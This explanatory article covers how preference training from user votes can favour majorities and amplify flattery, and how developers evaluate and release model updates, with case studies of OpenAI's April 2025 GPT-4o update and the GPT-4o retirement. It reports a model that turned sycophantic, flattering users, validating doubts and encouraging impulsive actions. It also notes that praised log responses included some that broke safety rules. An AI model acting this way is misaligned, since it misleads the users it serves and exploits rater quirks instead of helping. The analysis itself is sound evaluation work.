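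With β = 1, the trained model would give A 60% of the time, as often as users prefer it. With β = 0.5, it would give A 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, even a 51/49 split in users' preferences becomes a 60/40 split in the model's answers, and 55/45 becomes 88/12. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on votes without a separate reward model, has the same optimum. Training usually stops before reaching the optimum, so the actual shift may be smaller.

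Giving A nearly every time can be reasonable. If the model has to treat all users alike, always giving A pleases 60% of them, and no mixture of A and B pleases more. But the developer should know that this favors the majority, possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

### What a higher reward score means

During training, developers watch the average reward. In the example, it rises almost to its maximum, while the chance that a user gets the response they prefer rises only from 50% to 60%. That chance rises from 50% to 98% for the majority and falls from 50% to 2% for the minority. In a direct vote against the old version, with identical responses counted as ties, the new version would win about 55% of the vote. The reward curve alone doesn't show these results, so a rising score may mean only that the model fits the majority more closely.

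Developers also check what share of votes the reward model predicts correctly. When users disagree, this accuracy has a ceiling. If votes on every pair of responses split 70/30, a reward model that always favors the majority's choice predicts 70% of votes correctly, and no model given only the responses can do better. If votes are unanimous on half of the pairs and split 60/40 on the other half, the ceiling is 80%.

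An evaluator can estimate the ceiling from how often two different raters agree. If this rate is C, the ceiling lies between C and

(1 + √(2C − 1))/2

If two raters agree on 58% of comparisons, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting individual judgements is between 58% and 70%. The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained correctly predicted between 65% and 68% of individual judgements. That result could be mediocre or close to the maximum, depending on how divided the raters were.

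The choice of test labels can also raise the score without any change to the reward model. In the 70/30 case, the highest possible accuracy against the majority of three votes is 78%. Accuracy ignores confidence, so a model that gives the majority's response a 70% chance of being preferred and one that gives it a 99% chance are equally accurate on these pairs. Their average log loss, which training minimizes, is 0.61 for the first and 1.39 for the second, so both measures are worth reporting.

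Average accuracy can also hide a failure for one group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained single reward models on mixed data from two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, following a description of what each group wanted. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Weighted by group size |
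|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

If the test votes had the same mix of groups as the training votes, a developer would see about 69% accuracy whether the groups were equal in size or had a ratio of 10 to 1. But at 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the smaller group's preferences less accurately than a coin toss would. The developer could see this by recording who cast each test vote. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward must fit a group worse the more distinctive its preferences are and the smaller its share of the population is.

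### How training can magnify a taste for flattery

Training on pooled votes can also give a model habits that few users would ask for. Prolific examined 49,383 votes on 51 models and estimated that, for each standard deviation by which one response was more flattering than the other, its odds of winning were 1.33 times as high. A response one standard deviation more flattering would therefore win 57% of votes in an otherwise even contest. When Prolific controlled for each model's overall strength, the multiplier fell to 1.12 (plausible range 1.10 to 1.15), or 53% of votes.

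A reward model's input includes only the text, not which model wrote it. If stronger models write responses that are both better and more flattering, the reward model may attribute to flattery some of the votes that were due to better content. It can avoid this only to the extent that it detects the better content. At worst, it would learn a gap of ln(1.33) = 0.29 for flattery, when the effect of flattery itself is ln(1.12) = 0.11.

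Training then magnifies either gap. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely before training, but one is a standard deviation more flattering. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.29 would lead the trained model to give the flattering response 95% of the time, and a gap of 0.11 would lead it to do so 76% of the time. So training on even a correct estimate of users' slight taste for flattery would make the model considerably more flattering. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

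Controlling for model strength lowered the odds from 1.33 to 1.12, which suggests that the stronger models scored higher on flattery in these votes. Prolific instead attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to weak models that happen to flatter more, but then flattering responses would lose more often, and controlling for strength should raise the odds. AI models assigned the flattery scores and may have counted some of the warmth of good responses as flattery. If so, neither figure is exact.

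The average also doesn't show who likes being flattered. Everyone might pick the more flattering response 53% of the time, or a quarter of users might pick it 62% of the time while the rest have no preference. Either way, the trained model would flatter everyone. A leaderboard wouldn't reveal this change if competing models had changed in the same way, because, as Prolific points out, it shows only how models compare with each other. A developer can detect the change by scoring the old and new models' responses to the same prompts for flattery.

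### Rewards that include a spread

One remedy is to make the reward model predict disagreement. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether ordinary reward models already do this, in which case they should give two responses similar scores when raters are divided. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that the gap in scores is smaller for a randomly chosen divided pair than for a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Guessing gives 0.5. They counted a pair as divided only if there were significant preferences on both sides.

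The standard models trained in the study scored between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing. Two large, publicly available reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't help. On MultiPref, it lowered the average probability that the model assigned to the favored response from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters called ties. The model became less confident overall but no better at recognizing the pairs that divided raters.

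Zhang and colleagues then trained a model that gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much raters differ about it. A rater's reward for the response is a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. For two responses A and B, the difference between a rater's rewards has

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses similarly, and the researchers set it from the share of raters who declared a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same limits, with the sign reversed, apply to preferences for B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each verdict is close to the actual votes.

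In both columns of the table, the mean difference is 0.3 in favor of A, and only the standard deviation of the difference changes.

| Predicted verdict | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 34% |
| A slightly better | 34% | 13% |
| Tie | 60% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 5% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 27% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs the same gap in scores, even though raters hardly care about the first pair and sharply disagree about the second.

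The mean-and-variance model reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A related model, which predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both models predicted the preferred response with 66% to 68% accuracy, similar to the standard models. An earlier version of the method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, was only 53% accurate on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. It ignored ties and the strength of preferences, and treated the rewards of the two responses as independent.

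This gain is real but modest. Each test used 500 pairs, and if about 11% of those from MultiPref were divided, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04. The distributional models are probably better than guessing but would still misclassify many pairs. They also need several votes per pair for training, and a large spread may reflect careless rating as well as different tastes. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a language model with these rewards. They suggest that developers remove divided pairs or treat them separately during training, but someone still has to decide how the model should respond to such prompts.

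### Margins and filters

A cheaper remedy adjusts the loss according to how contested each pair is. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, ask an AI model for n judgements on each pair and calculate a margin

m = |votes for one response − n/2|/(n/2)

The margin is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.2 if they split six to four, and 0 if they split evenly. During training, the developer subtracts the margin from the reward gap before calculating the loss. A unanimous pair therefore needs a reward gap 1 larger than an evenly split pair to reach the same loss.

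To test this, three people estimated, for each of 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer each one. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. With so few pairs, the improvement may be partly due to chance.

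The ten judgements came from a single model, Llama 3 70B, with some randomness in its output. Like repeated verdicts from an AI judge, they may not reflect how users differ, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for such substitutes is mixed. The margin also widens the gap on agreed pairs without narrowing it on contested ones, so the final training step can still turn a 60/40 preference into near-certainty.

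Lin and colleagues instead recommend dropping contested pairs, because a single label represents a 95/5 preference fairly well but a 55/45 preference badly. They train an initial reward model, sort the pairs by the gap between the rewards it gives the two responses, and keep those with large gaps. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each, its verdicts were more consistent on pairs with larger gaps. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4's verdicts matched the original labels 83% of the time. They report that the language models they trained on the filtered data also did better, as judged by GPT-4.

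But filtering by reward gap may not remove the pairs that divide users. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward gaps do not reliably identify these pairs. On HelpSteer2, one of their models scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most raters declared a tie. The filter would therefore mainly discard pairs of similar responses and keep many disputed pairs, each with whichever label the majority or a single rater gave it.

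### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training separate reward models for different groups and then raising the reward of whichever group is doing worst. With their method, MaxMin-RLHF, the groups don't have to be known in advance. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's votes. It then retrains each model on the votes of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, every rater was in the right group after the fourth round.

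At each step of training the language model, MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted a positive tone and 20% wanted brevity. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short. This was a favorable case because a review can easily be both.

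A larger experiment compared win rates against the untrained model in three pairs of groups. The table shows the result for the second group in each pair, which was the minority when the data were unbalanced.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

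Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over training on the unbalanced data. But they describe MaxMin-RLHF as learning from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, the gain is 8 points in the first pair and 2 to 3 points in the other two. GPT-4 judged responses to only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Balancing the votes, which is much simpler, accounted for about half of the minority's gain in the first pair and most of it in the other two.

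The method also requires several votes from each rater, and the developer has to choose the number of groups. Rewards, like leaderboard scores, have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every reward for one group would fit the votes equally well but could change which group appears worst off. The developer therefore has to set a common zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the old version, and assume that one point means the same to everyone.

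If two groups want opposite things, a rule that protects the worst-off group may satisfy neither group well. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, and each user gets 1 point from their preferred response and nothing from the other. A model trained under this rule gives A and B equally often, so every user gets what they want half the time. The minority does far better than under ordinary training, but the share of users who get their preferred response falls from about 60% to 50%. The rule works best if there is a third response that both groups find acceptable.

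### How far training can fall short of average welfare

Any training method that learns only from votes might deliver less average benefit than is achievable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average benefit they could have had.

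The analysis measures each user's benefit from a response on a scale from 0 to 1. A user chooses x over y with probability σ(c × (benefit of x − benefit of y)), where c describes how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each user casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−c))

This limit is 1.08 for c = 1, when people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 73% of the time. It rises to 2.5 for c = 5, when they do so 99% of the time. The worst case is worse with more reliable voters because their votes show less about how strong their preferences are.

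For example, suppose c is 5 and 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other response. Nearly all of the minority's votes go to A, but the majority only slightly prefers the other responses and still chooses A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins 50% of its votes against each of the other responses, which also split evenly against each other. The votes therefore don't distinguish A from the others, although A's average benefit is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

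Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, rather than scoring responses. Standard training with a reward model can do worse. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, it ranks responses by Borda count, and its distortion for c = 5 can exceed 2.5 but not 6.4. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with c.

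The problem arises when raters mostly compare responses that the trained model will rarely give. Suppose nearly all votes compare A or B with a third response, C. The reward model will fit those votes well but may rank A and B in the wrong order. If the reference model almost never gives C, the penalty for departing from that model keeps C rare, and training chooses between A and B using the least reliable part of the ranking. Collecting comparisons between responses that the current model produces should reduce this risk.

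These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real training comes to them. Nash learning also doesn't preserve the split between users. If there are only two responses, 60% of users prefer one of them, and there is no penalty, it always gives that one.

### Training for different users

A developer can avoid some trade-offs between users by giving different users different responses. If 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, a model that knew each user's preference could please everyone, while a model that always gives A pleases only 60%. A model that has to guess each user's preference must be right more than 60% of the time to do better than always giving A. Age or country alone would rarely be enough to guess that accurately, but a user's instructions or past choices might be.

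*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users who belong to several known groups at once, such as programmers and beginners. Treating each combination of groups separately would be wasteful, since 20 groups can form about a million combinations. The paper's algorithm instead keeps a mixture of responses for each group, combines the mixtures for a user's groups, and updates them after that user's single vote. With enough votes, no group would much prefer any fixed mixture to the algorithm's responses, and every group gets the best possible worst-case guarantee on distortion. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the penalty allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

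One test of the algorithm used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated vote per person for training. Under the algorithm, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, which means the group got about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed mixture instead of about 78%. A second test used AI-generated ratings of six answers to one question. Neither test is much like a chatbot with millions of possible responses, and the theory covers only one prompt at a time.

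The number of votes needed depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, the developer needs about ten times as many votes in total as if it made up 10%, while adding more groups increases the total relatively little. The developer must also know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards, which raises privacy questions. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than it would be without them.

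When a model is personalized, each rater has to judge the responses that the model would give them, because they can't tell whether it adapted well to someone else. The evaluator should also check how personalization affects flattery, since a model that learns from each person's votes may be most flattering to the people who vote for flattering responses.

### Learning from complaints in chat logs

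Personalization requires information about each user, and developers already have a lot of it in their chat logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied whether models can learn from it in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labeled users' follow-up messages in 108 conversations from two public collections. A message could contain praise or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, or asking for missing information. More than half of the follow-up messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Some of the conversations came from an earlier study of feedback, so feedback may be less common in ordinary logs.

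Finding feedback automatically was difficult. In these conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

Praise was a risky signal. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and in the Chatbot Arena logs they were also less specific and less demanding. Many came from people who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it when it did what they asked. A developer who rewarded every praised response would therefore reward some that broke those rules.

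Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new responses to requests that had led to a complaint, one from the original request alone and the other from the request and the complaint. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on about 20,000 responses of each kind. Using the complaints improved the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8.

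A possible reason is that a complaint describes what one person wanted. When a reward model compared the two kinds of new response on the Chatbot Arena logs, the one that used the complaint won 48% of the time if the reward model also saw the complaint, but only 19% if it saw just the original request. A longer answer may be better for someone who complains that an answer is too short, but training on the longer answer without the complaint teaches the model to write at length for everyone who asks the same question. Keeping the complaint in the training example, as information about that user, would let the model learn when users want a longer answer.

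## Deciding whether to release the new version

After training, the developer has to decide whether to replace the old version with the new one. By then it usually has test scores, rater votes, staff opinions and some data from real users. These can conflict, partly because they reflect different people's views.

### Whose opinion each signal reflects

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI reviews updates to ChatGPT. The company first runs offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, with no users involved. Experts on its staff then talk to the model, and separate safety tests can block a release. Finally, a small number of users get the new version in an A/B test, which compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

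| Evidence | Whom it reflects | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The people who chose the prompts and the scoring | Qualities that nobody wrote a test for |
| Rater votes | Raters who judge single responses | Effects that build up over weeks |
| Expert impressions | A few experienced staff members | How common a problem is |
| A/B test | The users in the test, on average | Groups whose losses are smaller than others' gains |
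| Thumbs up or down | The users who click | Everyone else |
| Retention (the share of users who keep coming back) | Users who are free to leave | Why they stay |

If the developer assigns users to the two versions at random, an A/B test gives good evidence that the new version caused any difference between the groups. But most users see only one version, so the developer can't tell from the test how many would have preferred the other.

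Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are harder to interpret. Suppose the old version gets 600 thumbs up and 400 thumbs down for every 100,000 responses, and the new one gets 900 and 400. Approval has risen from 60% to 69% because of 300 extra clicks, or 0.3% of responses. The increase could mean that all users are slightly happier or that a few enthusiastic ones click more often.

Overall retention can also hide changes in opposite directions among different groups. In the example with coders, writers and advice seekers, advice seekers make up 20% of users and coders 50%. If retention falls by 10 percentage points among advice seekers, rises by 4 points among coders and stays the same among writers, the overall rate doesn't change. The evaluator therefore has to break down live results by group, as with votes.

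### Gains and losses behind a test score

An average test score can rise even when many individual answers get worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each version answered every question ten times, because a model's answers can vary between runs. The share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 38.6%.

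To find out which questions had changed, Cacioli adapted a measure that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved:

RCI = (new share correct − old share correct)/S

RCI is the Reliable Change Index, and S is the standard error of the difference between the two shares. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline. Cacioli set aside 1,048 questions on which the versions were always right or always wrong. Of the other 952, 34% improved, 28% got worse and 38% showed no reliable change. Gains outnumbered losses by only 51 questions.

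These percentages probably overstate the real changes. Cacioli used the same S, 0.085, for every question, so a difference of two answers out of ten counts as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores will differ by at least two about half the time by chance. The paper also gives two totals for the changed questions, 591 and 426. The 34% and 28% fit the first total, while its statement that 79% of the 2,000 questions didn't change fits the second.

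Larger changes are more convincing. Results changed by at least four answers out of ten on about 300 questions, and chance would account for at most about 110 of those. Both of the paper's totals include almost as many losses as gains, so the new version evidently got worse on many questions.

In economics, law and psychology, though not in physics, Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it got worse on. In a second comparison, Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but lower in law. These questions have correct answers, so differences in taste don't explain the losses. Even when everyone agrees on what counts as better, someone who uses the model for physics may be worse off with the higher-scoring version.

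Engineers call a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". Developers can look for these by running each question several times on both versions. By Cacioli's measure, running each version only once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed. Cacioli also cites a method that reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

### Approval today and benefit later

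People usually click thumbs up or down soon after they read a response, before they know whether it helped. Suppose someone plans to leave a secure job and put their savings into a restaurant. They may give a thumbs up to an encouraging response but not to one that points out a shortfall in their budget. A year later they might reverse those ratings, but the developer's data would still contain only the first ones.

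Retention covers a longer period but doesn't measure benefit directly. A tenant who settles a dispute with one good letter may not need the model again for months. A lonely user may return every night without feeling any better. Some phrases may also keep a conversation going without making it more useful. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…".

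A developer can ask users a few weeks later whether they followed the advice and whether they would want the same kind of response again. But many people won't answer, and a user's plan, such as opening a restaurant, can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. A quicker, more direct test is to give both versions enthusiastic users' plans that have known flaws and count how often each version mentions the flaws. If the new version gets more thumbs up but mentions fewer flaws, users are probably rewarding agreement.

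### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reports that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge responses, so that the responses look preferable without being better.

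The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. They were concerned about tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable results, and it released the update.

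OpenAI rolled out the new version on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake here was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. OpenAI also calls the release the wrong decision. But a developer can't always follow its testers' impressions, because experienced staff may dislike a change in tone that most users would welcome. When testers say that something is off, the developer can delay the release for a few days, ask them for examples, and use these to test both versions. Such a test might have revealed the sycophancy in OpenAI's release.

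OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't fully check it because the company didn't publish the size, length or results of the A/B test. They can't tell whether the test was too short, included too few people who wanted personal advice, or measured the wrong things. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

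After the withdrawal, OpenAI added a check for sycophancy to its release tests. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned to try new versions with volunteers before release and to describe known limitations with each update.

Monitoring after release can reveal unplanned effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automatic monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. A developer should therefore keep the old version ready to restore, and decide before release which results would lead it to withdraw the new one.

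### Three rules for the same votes

A developer can also decide in advance how to combine the results for different groups. Suppose the evaluator collects 400 votes from each group in the earlier example, with each vote from a different person. The 95% intervals show the range of plausible win rates.

| Group | Share of users | Win rate of the new version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 50% | 70% | 66% to 74% |
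| Writers | 30% | 40% | 35% to 45% |
| Advice seekers | 20% | 25% | 21% to 29% |
| All users, weighted | 100% | 52% | 49% to 55% |

The standard error of the weighted win rate is

√(Σ w² × p(1 − p)/400) ≈ 1.4 points

where w is a group's share of users and p is its win rate. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 2.8 points. It assumes that the shares of users are correct.

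The same votes lead to different decisions under different rules.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average above 50% | 52% | Release |
| Average clearly above 50% | Interval includes 50% | Don't release yet |
| Most groups prefer the new version | One group of three | Keep the old version |
| No group below 45% | Writers at 40%, advice seekers at 25% | Keep the old version |

Under the second rule, more votes could change the decision. If the win rates stayed the same, about 785 votes per group would be enough to put the whole interval above 50%. But more votes wouldn't help under the last two rules, because the writers and advice seekers would still prefer the old version.

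An evaluator can easily change the result of the majority-of-groups rule, even by accident, by dividing users differently. If the evaluator split coders into people who build websites, phone apps and databases, and all three groups preferred the new version, they would make up a majority of the five groups. The rule would favor a release even though no user had changed their mind. It also gives a group with 1% of users as much influence as one with 50%.

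A minimum for every group avoids the first problem in this example, because splitting up the coders doesn't help the advice seekers. But the developer has to decide what counts as proof that a group meets the minimum. Suppose a group casts 50 votes and splits evenly. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 36% to 64%. If the rule requires the whole interval to be above 45%, it blocks the release even though the group has no preference. If the rule blocks a release only when the whole interval is below 45%, a group with a measured win rate of 35% passes, because its interval reaches 48%. For a group that could suffer serious harm, collecting more votes is better than accepting either mistake.

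The advice seekers' 25% could mean that they find the new responses a little cold, or that the new version gives worse advice in a crisis. A large gain in coding might justify slightly colder responses, but worse advice in a crisis should stop the release whatever the average is. A sensible policy is to require a clear average gain and to treat any group's result below the minimum as a reason to delay the release and read the responses that lost.

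### How GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace all other models in ChatGPT, so that users wouldn't have to pick one for each task. Instead, ChatGPT switched automatically between variants of GPT-5. Business software could still use the older models through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

Many ChatGPT users objected to the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that some had treated their favorite models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that the switch broke routines others had carefully built around particular models, and that some people canceled their subscriptions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, maintained that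 GPT-5 was built to surpass GPT-4o in every respect, but many users disagreed.

On 8 August, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users. Willison quotes him as saying that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to support it. By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the model menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which he wrote that people were more attached to specific AI models than to earlier technologies.

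The protest showed that some users strongly preferred GPT-4o, but not how many. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* describes a study by Syracuse University researcher Huiqian Lai of nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o disappeared. Over 33% of the posts called the chatbot more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. A petition to keep it gathered over 20,000 signatures. These figures cover only people who chose to post or sign, and users who were satisfied with the change had little reason to do either.

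The protest also combined several complaints. Some people preferred GPT-4o's responses, while others objected to losing the choice of model or needed time to adapt their work. A rater who compares single responses can't express the last two complaints. A developer can learn more by giving users both versions for a few weeks and asking those who return to the old one why.

### What happened to GPT-4o afterwards

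On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time for work such as creative brainstorming, and liked its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI had since worked on the personality of newer models and added settings for tone. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

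That percentage is hard to interpret as a measure of preference. Free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. OpenAI didn't specify whether the 0.1% was a share of all users, including free ones. If it was, and one user in 20 paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. Low use is a good reason to think that most people had moved on, but people also tend to keep the app's default model.

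The settings did not satisfy everyone. Mint quotes one user who found the replacement, GPT-5.2, patronizing, and others who called GPT-4o a friend or creative partner. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people tried to recreate GPT-4o. Business customers could keep using it in their own customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

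GPT-4o also remained available through the API, but The Hans India reports that fans considered it worse than the more talkative version they had used in the app. As of November 2026, OpenAI planned to shut down the two dated versions still on its API list on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown.

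The campaign to save GPT-4o continued into October. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People with the necessary skills and computers could then run the model on their own, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw it if someone discovered a serious fault.

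OpenAI now often keeps an old model available for a while after releasing its successor. In May 2026 it announced a 90-day withdrawal period for o3 and a 30-day period for GPT-4.5. When it released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT in November, users could still select GPT-6, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

But there was another protest that month, over the planned withdrawal of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the older model considered GPT-6.2 inferior. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 scored higher than GPT-6 on OpenAI's internal tests, with 71.7% against 47.4% for understanding images and 78.1% against 62.5% for following complex instructions. These figures don't compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-5.6, and neither test measures whether people enjoy talking to the model, so the test results and the fans' complaint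 could both be correct.

### Alternatives to replacing the model for everyone

If the new version helps some users and hurts others, the developer can still release it and disclose the trade-off. In the example, the announcement could give the win rate for each group, so users would know what to expect and could look for another product if necessary. Disclosure takes little work and requires no extra model, but it doesn't improve the new version for the users it hurts.

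Keeping both versions can help them. If everyone in a group used the version that the group mostly prefers, users would get the response they prefer in

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 75% = 68%

of cases. The figure would be 52% if everyone had the new version and 48% if everyone kept the old one. But if the new version is the default and only a third of writers and advice seekers switch back, it falls to about 57%. The benefit therefore depends on whether people know about the choice and understand which version suits them.

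Two versions also cost more to run, test and maintain than one. OpenAI said it withdrew older models so that it could focus on improving the ones most people use. A temporary overlap is cheaper than keeping both permanently, and it gives people time to test their usual tasks on the new version. OpenAI recommends that developers who build software on its models run typical requests on both the old and new models and compare the responses, speed and cost before switching.

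Settings need only one underlying model. ChatGPT users, for example, can choose a friendly style or adjust the amount of warmth. This works well if people disagree about a quality that the setting can change, such as tone or length. It won't help a novelist who preferred the old version because its plot ideas were better. Settings also require more testing, since three settings with four positions each produce 64 combinations.

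A setting is useful only if the developer preserves what it does. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on each response because users preferred faster responses. People who wanted more thorough work could choose "Extended" thinking, but the update accidentally shortened that too. OpenAI restored the longer Extended time on 4 February, 25 days after the change.

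### Whether personalization removes the problem

Personalization adapts the model to each user's instructions, saved information or past choices. A coder could get short responses and an advice seeker could get warm ones, so nobody would have to accept responses suited to the average user. This might seem to make the release decision easy. OpenAI makes part of this argument when it says that a single default can't suit everyone.

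A developer that adapts responses to each user's past choices still has to pick the underlying model and a default for new users. If the new model gives worse legal advice, changing its tone won't correct the advice. Past choices can also be a poor guide, since the same person may ask for advice and write code, and may want encouragement one day and blunt criticism the next.

Personalization also makes versions harder to compare. A test of the default model shows little about a model that has adapted to one user for a year, and other people can't easily reproduce that user's results. The old version may have an unfair advantage, because the user wrote their instructions to correct its particular tendencies. An evaluator needs to compare the versions first without personalization, then with the same saved information, and then after users have had time to adjust their instructions to the new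 version.

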